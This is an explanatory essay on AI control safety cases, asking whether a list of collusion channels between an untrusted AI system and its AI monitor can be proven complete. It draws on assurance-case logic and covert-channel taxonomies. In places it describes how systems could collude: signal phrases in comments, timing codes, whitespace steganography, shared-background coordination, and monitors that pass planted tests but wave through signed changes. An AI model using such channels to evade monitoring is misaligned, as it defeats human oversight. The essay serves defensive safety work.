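# Can a list of AI collusion channels be shown to be complete?

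## Why does a control safety case need a list of collusion channels?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI systems. A control safety case relies on safeguards around an AI system and does not assume that the system is well-intentioned. Often, one safeguard is a second AI system that checks the first one's work. The developer must then argue that the two systems will not coordinate to defeat the check, usually by listing the ways they could coordinate and ruling out each one. If the list is missing a way, the argument fails even if the developer has ruled out everything on the list.

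### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the paper's illustration is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective is met, and the evidence (test results, expert consultations, reports from outside testers) supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. In the same illustration, the case expires once the model has improved beyond an agreed margin, and the developer must then write a new one.

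The developer has to show that the system is safe, because the starting assumption is that it is unsafe. A checklist of good practices is not enough to show this, and test results are enough only if the developer explains why. Another party then reviews the case, and someone with authority, such as a company's board or a regulator, decides.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries where assurance had meant following fixed design rules. Critics said these rules gave companies no reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and some safety engineers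 warn that they create a false sense of assurance.

For an AI system, the central argument can take several forms. In an argument from inability, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried, and supports this with tests of dangerous capabilities. In an argument from alignment, the developer grants that the system could do it and claims that it will not. An argument from control also grants the capability but leaves the system's intentions open: the claim is that the safeguards would stop an attempt. (Buhl and colleagues speak of safeguards more broadly, which also takes in protection against human misuse. Control is the case where the threat is the AI system itself.)

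Inability is the easiest of these to support while it lasts. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models could not cause an irreversible loss of human control. It added that more capable models might require other arguments. Alignment is harder to show. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes (sealed computing environments). A developer in that position needs a control argument for at least part of its work.

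### One system works and another checks

Suppose a company lets an AI system write and install thousands of changes a day to the company's own software. Nobody has time to read them all, so a second AI system, the monitor, reads each change along with a record of the steps that led to it and gives it a suspicion score. Any change that scores above a threshold goes to an engineer. The system that writes the changes is untrusted, meaning that the safety case must allow for the possibility that it is working against its developers. Buhl and colleagues' illustration includes a similar but more modest arrangement, in which an AI assistant watches how people use a model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

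The value of the check depends on the monitor acting separately. Take some invented numbers. Left to itself, the monitor misses one harmful change in a hundred. Let *c* be the probability that it cooperates with the untrusted system on any given harmful change, in which case the change always passes. The chance that a harmful change gets through is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01.

This chance is 1% if *c* is zero and 5.95% if *c* is 5%. If the company improves the monitor tenfold, so that on its own it misses one change in a thousand, the chance with *c* still at 5% falls only to about 5.1%. No improvement in the monitor's accuracy can bring the chance below *c*. Coordination also does damage that the formula leaves out, because a low suspicion score gives the engineers a reason not to look.

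The company would have little reason to worry about *c* if it had solid grounds for trusting the monitor. But a much weaker model could overlook subtle sabotage, so the monitor may be another copy of the untrusted system or a closely related model. In that case, most reasons to doubt the untrusted system are also reasons to doubt the monitor.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Collusion is coordination between AI systems that defeats a safeguard that relies on them acting separately. A collusion channel is any way such coordination can arise. Some channels carry a message, such as an odd phrase in a code comment that the monitor recognises as a request to let the change pass. Other channels need no message. For example, two copies of one model might settle on the same policy because they share a background and each can work out what the other would do.

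Two systems can also fail together without colluding. For example, similar training may leave both unable to detect that a change weakens an encryption routine, so the change gets through just as it would under collusion.

The company can estimate the rate of shared mistakes by planting known flaws in the stream of changes and counting how many the monitor misses. This count is a fair guide if the planted flaws resemble the real ones, but under collusion it may be no guide at all. A colluding monitor could report every planted flaw and still pass the changes that carry the agreed sign, or it could behave well whenever it recognises a test. The test therefore estimates the 0.01 in the formula above but leaves *c* unknown.

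In a borderline case, the untrusted system may know of a blind spot in the monitor and aim for it. This is not collusion by the definition above, because the monitor is honest but fallible and contributes nothing to the plan. The safety case still has to account for such attacks in the monitor's miss rate, which the company should measure with flaws that a capable attacker has chosen.

### The argument in three lines

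Reduced to its skeleton, the usual argument against collusion runs:

1. These are the collusion channels between the untrusted system and the monitor.
2. For each of them, either a safeguard blocks it or it is too weak to carry what an attack would need.
3. There are no others.

It follows that the two systems cannot collude, or at least cannot do so well enough to matter.

A control safety case needs the list because it must conclude that two systems cannot coordinate by any means, and no single experiment establishes that. Listing the channels splits this conclusion into smaller claims that evidence can support, such as that the two systems have no writable file in common, or that a filter rewrites every comment before the monitor reads it. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. AISI gives a similar reason for working out safety cases in detail, which is that people can check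 a detailed sketch for holes more easily than a high-level argument. In AISI's brief example of a control case, a red team tries to break the control system, but the result means little until the developer specifies the deployment, the control mechanisms and the limits on what the red team may do.

The third line is the completeness claim, that every possible collusion channel falls under some item on the list. Safety engineers would call this a side-claim, meaning a supporting claim that must hold for the step to the conclusion to be valid. They would call a specific reason to doubt it a defeater. The completeness claim is harder to support than the claims about individual channels, because nobody can run an experiment on a channel that nobody has thought of. It is also harder to review, because a reviewer can see and criticise weak evidence that a filter works, but nothing in the document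 shows that a channel is missing.

Other safety arguments rely on lists with the same weakness. The inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch, for example, consists of a set of dangerous capabilities and evidence that the system lacks each of them. The developer supports the choice of capabilities with a risk identification report, a taxonomy of risks, outside verification and a consultation of experts. A developer could support a list of collusion channels in the same way. But collusion adds a difficulty, because an untrusted system might look for channels that the list omits.

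### How far developers use safety cases in 2026

In 2024, safety cases for advanced AI were mostly still plans. AISI noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policies for more capable models, and that Google DeepMind's framework listed a safety case validated by a red team as one of its levels of mitigation. AISI was also organising research on safety case sketches, and cautioned against expecting high confidence from them yet.

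OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. The company called this "an aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could soon match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds new complexity. As The Indian Express reported, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out the deployment of finished models, inside or outside the developer, and deployment is the stage for which the software company in the example above would need its argument.

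Some of the proposed procedures deal with lists and what they omit. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news summary by 卜, a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer holds a veto. The monitoring must reliably catch *known* types of misbehaviour. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. That plan makes sense only if OpenAI expects some of its lists to turn out incomplete.

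In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi went through the guidelines and listed an item on "residual risk completeness". He added only that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern", without explaining why. He concluded that fully implementing the guidelines would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

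Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced processes such as safety cases, and that its new requirements were slowing the release of models. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. The company monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which they use tools. Since the July break-in at Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, it has also had teams of its strongest models attack its own containment. These teams try, among other things, to communicate with agents from which they are supposed to be isolated, so part of the exercise is in effect a search for collusion channels. This is OpenAI's own account. It shows that safety cases are now part of the company's process, but not whether a reviewer from the nuclear industry would accept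 one.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, doubt that AI safety cases qualify as safety cases. They point out that the argument for using safety cases in AI rests on their record in other industries, and that this record offers no support unless AI also adopts the methods behind it. In established practice, a safety case relies on a systematic search for hazards and continues from a system's design until its retirement. They argue that the AI literature concentrates on the moment of deployment. They also find claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two, including a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

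Part of this criticism is a little harsh. Buhl and colleagues do say that developers in some fields start a safety case before building the system and update it throughout its life, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues touch on the matter. OpenAI's later proposal starts with training. The complaint about missing arguments is more serious for anyone who relies on a list of collusion channels. The York researchers object that AI developers present a system as safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. An aircraft, they argue, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are no substitute for those. Their objection applies to the claim "We looked for further channels and found none." Following their advice, the company in the example would start looking for channels while it was still deciding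 what the untrusted system and the monitor would share (training data, files, memory), and its reasons for thinking the list complete would come partly from those decisions.

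## What makes an argument by elimination valid?

The three-line argument against collusion is an argument by elimination. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This one is valid only if the list of collusion channels is complete and channels that fail individually also fail in combination.

### The argument written out

Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be the items on the list. Each item covers a class of routes. "Shared files", for instance, covers every file that both systems can reach. A route fails if the untrusted system and the monitor cannot use it to defeat the check. The argument then runs:

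1. Every route under *c*₁ fails, every route under *c*₂ fails, and so on up to *c*ₙ.
2. Every possible route falls under at least one of *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ.
3. Therefore every possible route fails, and the two systems cannot collude.

The argument needs line 2, the completeness claim, because without it line 1 can be true while the conclusion is false. This happens if the systems can collude through even one route that isn't on the list. Suppose the list consists of shared files, code comments and network connections, and the company has a mathematical proof that each of these fails. Suppose also that the monitor can tell how long the untrusted system took over each change, and that the two systems use short and long delays as a code. Line 1 is still true, but the systems collude. Stronger proofs about files, comments and connections would not help, because they would hold whether or not the delays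 carried a message.

Line 3 also moves from "every route fails" to "the two systems cannot collude", which follows only if the systems gain nothing by using several routes together.

### What a step over a list requires

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives rules for steps of this kind in assurance cases, which include safety cases. It distinguishes deductive steps, in which the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, from inductive steps, in which the subclaims only support it strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, because an inductive step contains a doubt that nobody has specified.

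The framework allows five kinds of step. The one that matters here is decomposition, which splits a claim over the items of a list, such as components, hazards or collusion channels. A decomposition is deductive only if the list is complete and the claim distributes over the items, meaning that it holds of the whole if it holds of each item. The developer states these conditions in a side-claim, and the step takes the form

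(side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ) ⊃ parent claim,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that the side-claim is logically no different from the other subclaims. If a developer spends thirty pages on filters and one sentence on completeness, one of the premises is nearly bare.

Evidence about the listed channels cannot fill that gap. Bloomfield and Rushby judge a piece of evidence E for a claim C by how much more probable E is if C is true than if C is false. One measure they cite, from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is

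log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ].

Let C be "the list is complete" and let E be "the filter removed every hidden message in our tests". The measure of how strongly E supports C is zero if E is equally probable whether or not C is true. The filter would do equally well in those tests if the list were missing a channel, so E's support for C is about zero. To show that the list is complete, the developer needs separate evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a hazard analysis.

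Whether a claim about each part also holds for the whole depends on the claim. If no box on a lorry contains explosives, the load contains none, but if every box weighs less than a tonne, the load may still weigh ten tonnes. In the argument against collusion, the developer claims that each channel is either blocked or too weak. If every channel is blocked, the whole set is blocked, provided the systems cannot use one channel to unblock another. But several channels that each carry too little for an attack may together carry enough. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a decomposition over hazards to consider the hazards in combination as well as individually. Ten channels have 1,013 combinations of two or more. No developer will test them all, so the argument has to cover every combination at once, for example by setting a limit on the total that the channels can carry.

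Safeguards can also interfere with one another. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses a system with two redundant parts, either of which can keep it safe alone. The case where both parts work still needs its own subclaim, because they might get in each other's way. In the software company, a filter that rewrites comments could erase the odd phrases that a separate detector was looking for.

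### How one open doubt affects the whole case

Assurance 2.0 records a doubt as a defeater attached to a particular point in the argument. In the 2024 report's opening example, the defeater is the objection that a decomposition has overlooked some cases, and it is attached to the decomposition's side-claim. Even before anyone investigates it, this defeater leaves the top claim unsupported.

Under the rules behind this result, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. In an ordinary decomposition, the parent claim is true if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true, and unsupported otherwise. A claim with a defeater attached is also unsupported until someone shows that the defeater is false, however much evidence there is for the claim.

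Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The top claim is that the light is OK. It splits into three subclaims (the bulb is OK, the switch is OK, the wiring is OK), and a side-claim is that these are the only cases to consider. All of these claims initially count as true. Then someone raises an objection, or defeater, that a part might work today and fail soon afterwards. The electrician can answer it for the bulb, which is a long-life LED, but nobody has developed an answer for the switch and the wiring. The defeater therefore remains open, so the side-claim and the top claim become unsupported, although nobody has found anything wrong with the three parts. The remedy is to rewrite the case to cover the near future as well as the present.

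The list in this example included every part but left out time, which affects all of them. A list of collusion channels could be incomplete in the same way if it described what two systems share on the day of deployment but ignored what later updates would add.

A gap in the list makes the top claim unsupported rather than false, because the gap does not show that the light will fail. Likewise, if a channel is missing from the list, the company no longer has grounds for saying that two AI systems cannot collude, but this does not show that they are colluding.

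*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to advanced AI. Until someone refutes or confirms a defeater, every claim above it is unsupported, and any probability attached to those claims is meaningless. By this standard, a company's 99% confidence in "no collusion" would be meaningless while a doubt about completeness was still open. This is strict, but I think a looser rule would make it too easy to offset that doubt with good results on the listed channels.

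A developer can deal with a defeater by refuting it, changing the case or the system, or accepting it as a residual risk. Accepting it requires a recorded judgement that the risk is small enough, which requires some estimate of how likely an unlisted route is.

Refutation works well for specific doubts, such as whether a bulb will last. The doubt that there may be a channel nobody has thought of is harder to refute, because there is no object to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby face the same difficulty with hazards. They concede that nobody can know that a hazard analysis has found everything, so the step establishes only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. They nevertheless suggest that a developer may support the side-claim with evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method. That convention is sensible where the method has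 a long record, but methods for finding collusion channels do not yet have one.

### Three meanings of "complete"

One typical side-claim in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is that the subclaims partition the parent claim, meaning that they divide it with nothing left over. A developer who says this about a list of channels can mean at least three things.

The list may be exhaustive by logic. Every route either uses a shared file or does not, so "shared files" and "everything else" together cover all routes, and the completeness claim needs no evidence. But "everything else" is a catch-all class, an item that makes a classification exhaustive without specifying what it contains. To establish line 1 of the argument, the developer must still show that every route in that class fails. Logical completeness is useful when the developer can prove something about every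 member of each class, including members that nobody has described. For example, if the monitor's only output is a single yes or no, it can send back at most that one answer, whatever route influenced it.

A list can also be complete relative to a model. Suppose the company has a diagram of the files, processes and connections that either system can reach. A program can list every path between the two systems in the diagram, and the company can truthfully claim that the diagram contains no others. To extend that claim to the real machines, the company needs a side-claim that the diagram leaves out nothing that could carry a signal. A diagram without timing would miss the code made of delays. *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a talk from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applies the same reasoning to formal proofs. Even when a proof is correct, the case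 must still address doubts about the model. Relative completeness is useful because engineers can investigate whether the diagram matches the machines.

Finally, "complete" may mean that nobody has found any more channels. By itself, this shows only that the searchers know of no others. How much more a developer can conclude depends on who searched, how they searched, and whether they would have noticed another channel if one existed.

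Developers can easily confuse different meanings of "exhaustive". A team might draw its categories from a diagram, add "other" to make the list look exhaustive, and then dismiss "other" because nobody could think of an example. Including "other" does make the list logically exhaustive, but the argument still depends on nobody having found more channels.

### Arguing by removing doubts

Some safety engineers build their whole case for a claim by starting with reasons it might be false and trying to remove them one at a time. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the ways it could be wrong. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute adapted it for engineering and named it eliminative argumentation.

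Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate argument by elimination with the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the design deals with entry errors caused by the keypad. They list three ways this could be false: a user presses two keys at once, users read the markings differently, or a single press registers twice. They connect these to the claim with the rule that if the designers have dealt with every *identified* design error, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the design. They then raise a doubt about this rule, which is that the designers may not have identified every relevant error.

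Goodenough and colleagues call this kind of doubt an undercutting defeater because it challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion, not the premises themselves. A rebutting defeater offers a counterexample to a claim, and an undermining defeater challenges the evidence. The doubt about completeness is therefore explicit, and a reviewer can see that nobody has answered it.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of doubts identified and *i* the number removed. For the claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous, they identify six doubts and remove four, so confidence is 4|6. They warn that this is neither a fraction nor a probability, but it is easy to misread when one of the doubts concerns completeness. A company that had ruled out ten channels but had no answer to the completeness doubt would score 10|11, which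 looks nearly finished, yet its top claim would be unsupported under the rules of Assurance 2.0. Goodenough and colleagues would probably agree that the count misleads here, since they say that the remaining doubts matter more than the total.

A developer can also manipulate the count by adding trivial doubts and then removing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that developers record why they raised or dismissed each doubt and what assumptions they relied on. A company that dismissed the timing channel because the two systems ran on separate machines would have to write that down, and a reviewer could reopen the question if the machines were later merged.

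Starting from doubts might seem to avoid the need for a complete list, but it does not. To refute "the systems can collude" by refuting each way in which they could, the developer needs the premise

collusion ⊃ (*c*₁ works ∨ *c*₂ works ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ works),

where ∨ means "or". This says that any collusion must use a listed channel, which is the completeness claim again.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt. Taken literally, that goes further than the 2013 paper, in which he and his colleagues admit that further doubts are always possible and that in practice people stop when no further doubt seems credible. So a developer has to decide whether "we may have missed a channel" is a credible doubt when nobody can name the channel.

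### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often accept a theory because it is the only one left after they have rejected its rivals. Philosophers of science have argued over whether such reasoning can be conclusive. The physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that it ever could be, and asked whether anyone would dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable (recounted in Konstantinou 2022, a seminar handout on Kyle Stanford's "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives").

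The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a historical argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Elimination is reliable only if scientists have considered all plausible alternatives. Mizrahi's reconstruction of the argument, which follows an earlier one, starts from the premise that past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their successful theories. It concludes that present scientists fail in the same way, so nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination. Votsis notes in a review of the book that the evidence of the time supported the missing alternatives roughly as well as the accepted theory. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, could not weigh Newton's theory of gravity against general relativity, because nobody had thought of it yet.

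If Stanford is right, a general doubt can be credible even when nobody can give the details. For a list of collusion channels, the corresponding evidence would be a record of earlier lists that seemed complete but were not.

Critics have replied that the failures of individual scientists do not show that science as a whole fails. Ruhmkorff (2011) examines two answers to this criticism in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* and finds neither adequate. The criticism seems fair for science, where thousands of people may work on a theory for decades. A safety case gets far less scrutiny, since a few people inside one company may draw up the list and outsiders may never learn enough about the system to add to it. If anything, the criticism is a reason to show the list to more people.

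Ruhmkorff also argues that Stanford has not provided evidence that theories accepted now or in the future are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. By analogy, gaps in old lists would not prove that a new list has a gap. This point helps a developer less than it helps a physicist, because the developer has to show that the system is safe, and a lack of evidence for a missing channel does not show that.

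*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises a more practical objection, that a general duty for scientists to treat their theories as mere instruments could disrupt science, partly because it is unclear how far Stanford's argument reaches. Scientists may need some belief in their theories to keep working on them. But a reviewer can decide whether to allow a deployment without believing that the list is complete, and can leave that question open without giving up the research.

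Mizrahi argues that if Stanford's argument is good, so is a parallel argument that philosophers may have failed to conceive of serious objections to their views. That would cast doubt on Stanford's argument too. The parallel argument also fits safety cases rather closely, since an objection that nobody has conceived is an unlisted defeater. A developer can overlook not only a channel but also a reason why the evidence about a listed channel is bad.

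McCoy, who defends eliminative reasoning, holds that the problem can be solved in principle, although scientists may lack the evidence to do so in practice. Engineers have one advantage over physicists, who cannot redesign nature to fit fewer theories, because a company can redesign its system to allow fewer channels. For instance, it can give the untrusted system and the monitor no shared storage and fix the time at which each result is released.

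## How are lists of channels drawn up?

A developer can draw up a list of collusion channels in two ways. One is to collect known examples, such as shared files, odd phrases in code comments and delays, into an open checklist that can be added to later. The other is to divide all conceivable cases of collusion with yes-or-no questions, which produces a partition in which every case falls into exactly one class.

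The software company from the earlier example could write a one-page checklist in an afternoon, using research papers, incident reports and its engineers' guesses. Each entry would be concrete enough to test, but the company would have no reason to think the checklist was complete. A partition covers every possible channel from the start, but some of its classes may be so vague that nobody knows which channels they contain.

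### A partition from three questions

Suppose the untrusted system and the monitor have coordinated in some way. The company can ask:

1. Did anything pass between the two systems during operation? This includes any way in which the behaviour of one system affects what the other receives, whether directly or through other machines.
2. If so, did any of it pass through a medium that the company had not permitted for that purpose?
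3. If nothing passed, did the systems share anything beforehand, such as training data or instructions?

The answers give four classes:

| Class | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted media | Something passed, all of it through permitted media | An odd phrase in a comment that the monitor is supposed to read |
| Unpermitted media | Something passed, at least some of it through an unpermitted medium | Short and long delays that serve as a code |
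| Shared background | Nothing passed, but the systems shared something beforehand | Two copies of one model that each work out what the other would do |
| Everything else | Nothing passed, and the systems shared nothing beforehand | None yet |

Let *T* mean that something passed, *U* that some of it used an unpermitted medium, and *S* that the systems shared something beforehand. With ¬ for "not", the claim that the four classes cover every case is

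(*T* ∧ ¬*U*) ∨ (*T* ∧ *U*) ∨ (¬*T* ∧ *S*) ∨ (¬*T* ∧ ¬*S*).

The first two terms together are equivalent to *T* and the last two to ¬*T*, so the formula reduces to *T* ∨ ¬*T*, which is always true. The list is therefore logically exhaustive.

The logic works only if each question has a definite answer. For example, the company permits comments so that engineers can understand the code, but the untrusted system might hide a message in the number of spaces at the end of each line. Until the company defines "permitted medium" precisely enough to settle whether this counts, two reviewers could put the same route in different classes.

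The order of the questions also matters. An odd phrase can work as a request only if the monitor can interpret it, which it may be able to do because the two systems had the same training. The partition classes this route under permitted media, although it also depends on shared background. A company that examined shared background only in cases where nothing passed would miss its role here.

### What the catch-all class hides

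The catch-all class, "everything else", is not empty, even though the systems in it exchange nothing and have no common past. For example, two systems could read the same outside web page while they work, and the page could lead each of them to the same plan. The partition covers this route, but that would not help a company that had never thought of it.

The company could add a fourth question, about common sources during operation. The web page would then have its own class, and "everything else" would be smaller. Each further question likewise splits off one described class and leaves an undescribed remainder.

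No test can cover the whole catch-all class. To test a particular channel, the company sets it up, lets the systems use it and measures what gets through. The catch-all class is defined only by what it excludes, so there is nothing to set up. The company could run two systems that, as far as it knows, exchange and share nothing, and look for signs of coordination, but the result would apply only to the conditions it created.

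The company could instead define shared background so broadly that "everything else" has no members. If a common language or a general ability to reason counts as something shared, any two capable AI systems share something. The former members of "everything else" would then belong to shared background. If the company's evidence about shared background is that the two systems learned from different data, that evidence does not apply to these added members.

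Any broad class has this weakness, even if it has a name. "Unpermitted media" includes delays, heat, power consumption and every other physical trace that one machine can leave for another. A partition leaves no route unlisted, because every route falls under some item, but a route inside a broad class can be just as unexamined as one missing from a checklist. In the argument by elimination, a partition only moves the weakness from the claim that the list is complete to the claim that every route under each item fails. The developer still needs just as much evidence.

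Partitions are still useful because they show where to look. A sensible compromise is to use a partition for the top level and keep a checklist inside each class. Engineers can fill in some of these checklists systematically from what the systems have in common, as is done in computer security with a table called the shared resource matrix. The safety case should then state, for each class, whether the evidence covers the whole class or only the channels listed.

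### Published taxonomies of AI collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. Its three top-level categories come close to a partition. Where people want AI agents to cooperate, agents with the same goal may miscoordinate and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Where people do not want them to cooperate, they may collude. But a footnote mentions further risks that fall outside these categories because they come mainly from the agents' incompetence or vulnerabilities, whatever their objectives.

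Under collusion, the report by Hammond and colleagues switches to an open checklist with two instances, markets and steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking content). They call the report's instances "several important" ones, so the list is a selection. They also describe their seven risk factors as "not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive". One of these factors, network effects, includes failures that occur together because the systems are alike. A company whose monitor is a copy of the untrusted system has to worry about this similarity, but would not find it listed under collusion. This is not a fault in a survey of research, but it would be one in a safety case that copied the survey's list.

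Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, find "at least two broad forms" of AI collusion in the literature, and they are the same two. Their own five-category taxonomy classifies the remedies that people use against collusion, such as sanctions and audits. Even with a complete set of remedies, a developer would not know which channels exist.

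Idowu and colleagues also take from economics a distinction between explicit and tacit collusion. As they describe it, firms that collude tacitly observe and match each other's moves, so under the partition above they still exchange something. Two copies of a model that settle on one policy without observing each other fit neither description. A developer who treated the distinction as a yes-or-no question about communication, and therefore as exhaustive, would leave out shared background, the only class on the company's list that needs no exchange and still has a known example.

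*When can we trust untrusted monitoring?* (Gardner-Challis, Morgan S and colleagues, February 2026) also bases a safety case sketch on a taxonomy of collusion strategies and identifies gaps that remain unsolved.

### Eleven patterns, then twenty, then two

These AI taxonomies are too new to show how well such lists last. Computer security has better evidence from its work on covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody designed or permitted them to. Steffen Wendzel and various co-authors have classified covert channels in computer networks for more than a decade and have revised their classes several times.

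*A Pattern-based Survey and Categorization of Network Covert Channel Techniques* (Wendzel, Zander and colleagues, 2014) analysed 109 techniques from 1987 to 2013 and reduced them to 11 patterns. A pattern is a general way of hiding data, such as writing it into an unused part of a network packet. That pattern accounted for 24 techniques, two others for 21 each and a fourth for 10, so four patterns covered 76 of the 109 techniques (69.7%).

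The 2014 catalogue by Wendzel and colleagues combines both kinds of list. At the top are two-way divisions: the sender hides data either in the content of packets or in their timing, either in the payload (the part that carries the user's data) or outside it, and either changes the packet's structure or preserves it. The patterns under these divisions form an open list. The catalogue leaves out the payload branch as beyond its scope. For some patterns, Wendzel and colleagues found fewer than three techniques in the literature and added their own ideas to reach three, so published research had not covered every possible technique even for the known patterns.

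Wendzel and colleagues derived 11 patterns from 109 techniques, so all 109 were bound to fit. Their fit is therefore no evidence that the 11 patterns are complete. A fair test needs techniques that the researchers had not seen when they derived the patterns.

The Information Hiding Patterns Project's *Network Covert Channel Taxonomy*, a later version of the 2014 catalogue, has 20 numbered patterns. It keeps ten of the original 11 and splits the other into two. The remaining eight date from 2016, 2018 and 2021. Four of them concern the payload, which the 2014 catalogue deliberately left out, and three of those four adapt older patterns to it.

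The other four are a bigger problem for a claim of completeness because they belong to the timing branch, which the original catalogue did cover. In one, the sender uses bursts of traffic to warm the processor of someone else's computer, and the receiver detects the effect on that computer's clock. Two more make other machines reconnect or reset their connections. The fourth, the timing of message sequences, is less clearly new, since the 2014 catalogue already listed a similar technique from 1989 under gaps between packets.

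The maintainers did fit many later techniques into existing patterns, including a 2019 method that leaves messages in another machine's address cache and a 2021 method that uses one-time passwords. But the list gives no total for the techniques published since 2013, so it does not show how often a new technique needs a new pattern. The number of patterns also depends on judgement. Wendzel and colleagues proposed that only a technique that needs a new pattern should count as very novel, which gives researchers a reason to claim one. They planned to have moderators check such claims, and stricter moderators would have produced a shorter list from the same research.

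Wendzel and his co-authors have since also changed the kind of class they use:

| Version | Scope | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 catalogue | Network traffic, without the payload | 11 patterns |
| Later network list | Network traffic, with the payload | 20 patterns |
| 2021 revision | Steganography in general | 7 main patterns for embedding data |
| 2025 taxonomy | All known domains of steganography | 2 main patterns, with 7 sub-patterns |

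*A Revised Taxonomy of Steganography Embedding Patterns* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2021) dropped some of the questions that had organised the earlier list. It dropped the distinction between payload and non-payload, which had seemed clear for networks, because a picture inside a packet is payload to a network engineer but the main object to someone who hides messages in pictures. It also stopped separating changes of structure from changes of meaning, because one operation can cause either. Moving the word "not" within a sentence, for instance, may break the grammar or reverse the sense. A stricter definition of timing moved packet loss and processor temperature out of the timing branch. Yes-or-no questions that work in one field can thus lose their definite answers when the field widens, and the same could happen to the company's question about permitted media.

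The 2021 group checked that the new patterns could represent how every previously known network pattern embeds data. They did not claim the same for future patterns, and wrote that steganography in machine learning might lead to new ones.

In *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods*, Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the 2021 version had inconsistencies and lacked patterns for several domains. They presented the new taxonomy as fitting "all known domains of steganography", so they claimed completeness only for the domains people know about. The taxonomy has only two main patterns for embedding a message. A sender can change a state or value, or make some element occur at a chosen place or time. Message reordering falls partly under each pattern, but this overlap does no harm in a safety case, because only gaps matter there.

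The number of patterns fell from 20 to two because the classes became wider, not because there are fewer ways to hide a message. It is hard to imagine a signal that involves neither a changed value nor an element in a chosen place, so if no future technique requires a third main pattern, that will be only weak evidence that researchers have found the important channels. By contrast, new techniques sometimes did not fit the narrower patterns. All of these patterns require something to pass between sender and receiver, so a developer who borrowed the taxonomy would still have nothing to list under shared background.

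A technique can fit an old class and still contradict what a developer believed about that class. Wendzel, Schmidbauer and colleagues (2022) observed that all covert channels described until then required the sender either to create innocent-looking traffic or to modify someone else's. Anyone drawing up a partition at the time could easily have taken "create or modify" as exhaustive. Wendzel and colleagues then presented what they called a new class, history covert channels, in which the sender points to unaltered traffic that other machines have produced. Weissenborn and Wendzel (2025), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, announced a further "new paradigm" that applies the idea to timing patterns. Researchers benefit from calling their work new, so such announcements deserve some skepticism. But Wendzel, who led the 2014 catalogue and knew its patterns as well as anyone, was still announcing additions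 11 years later.

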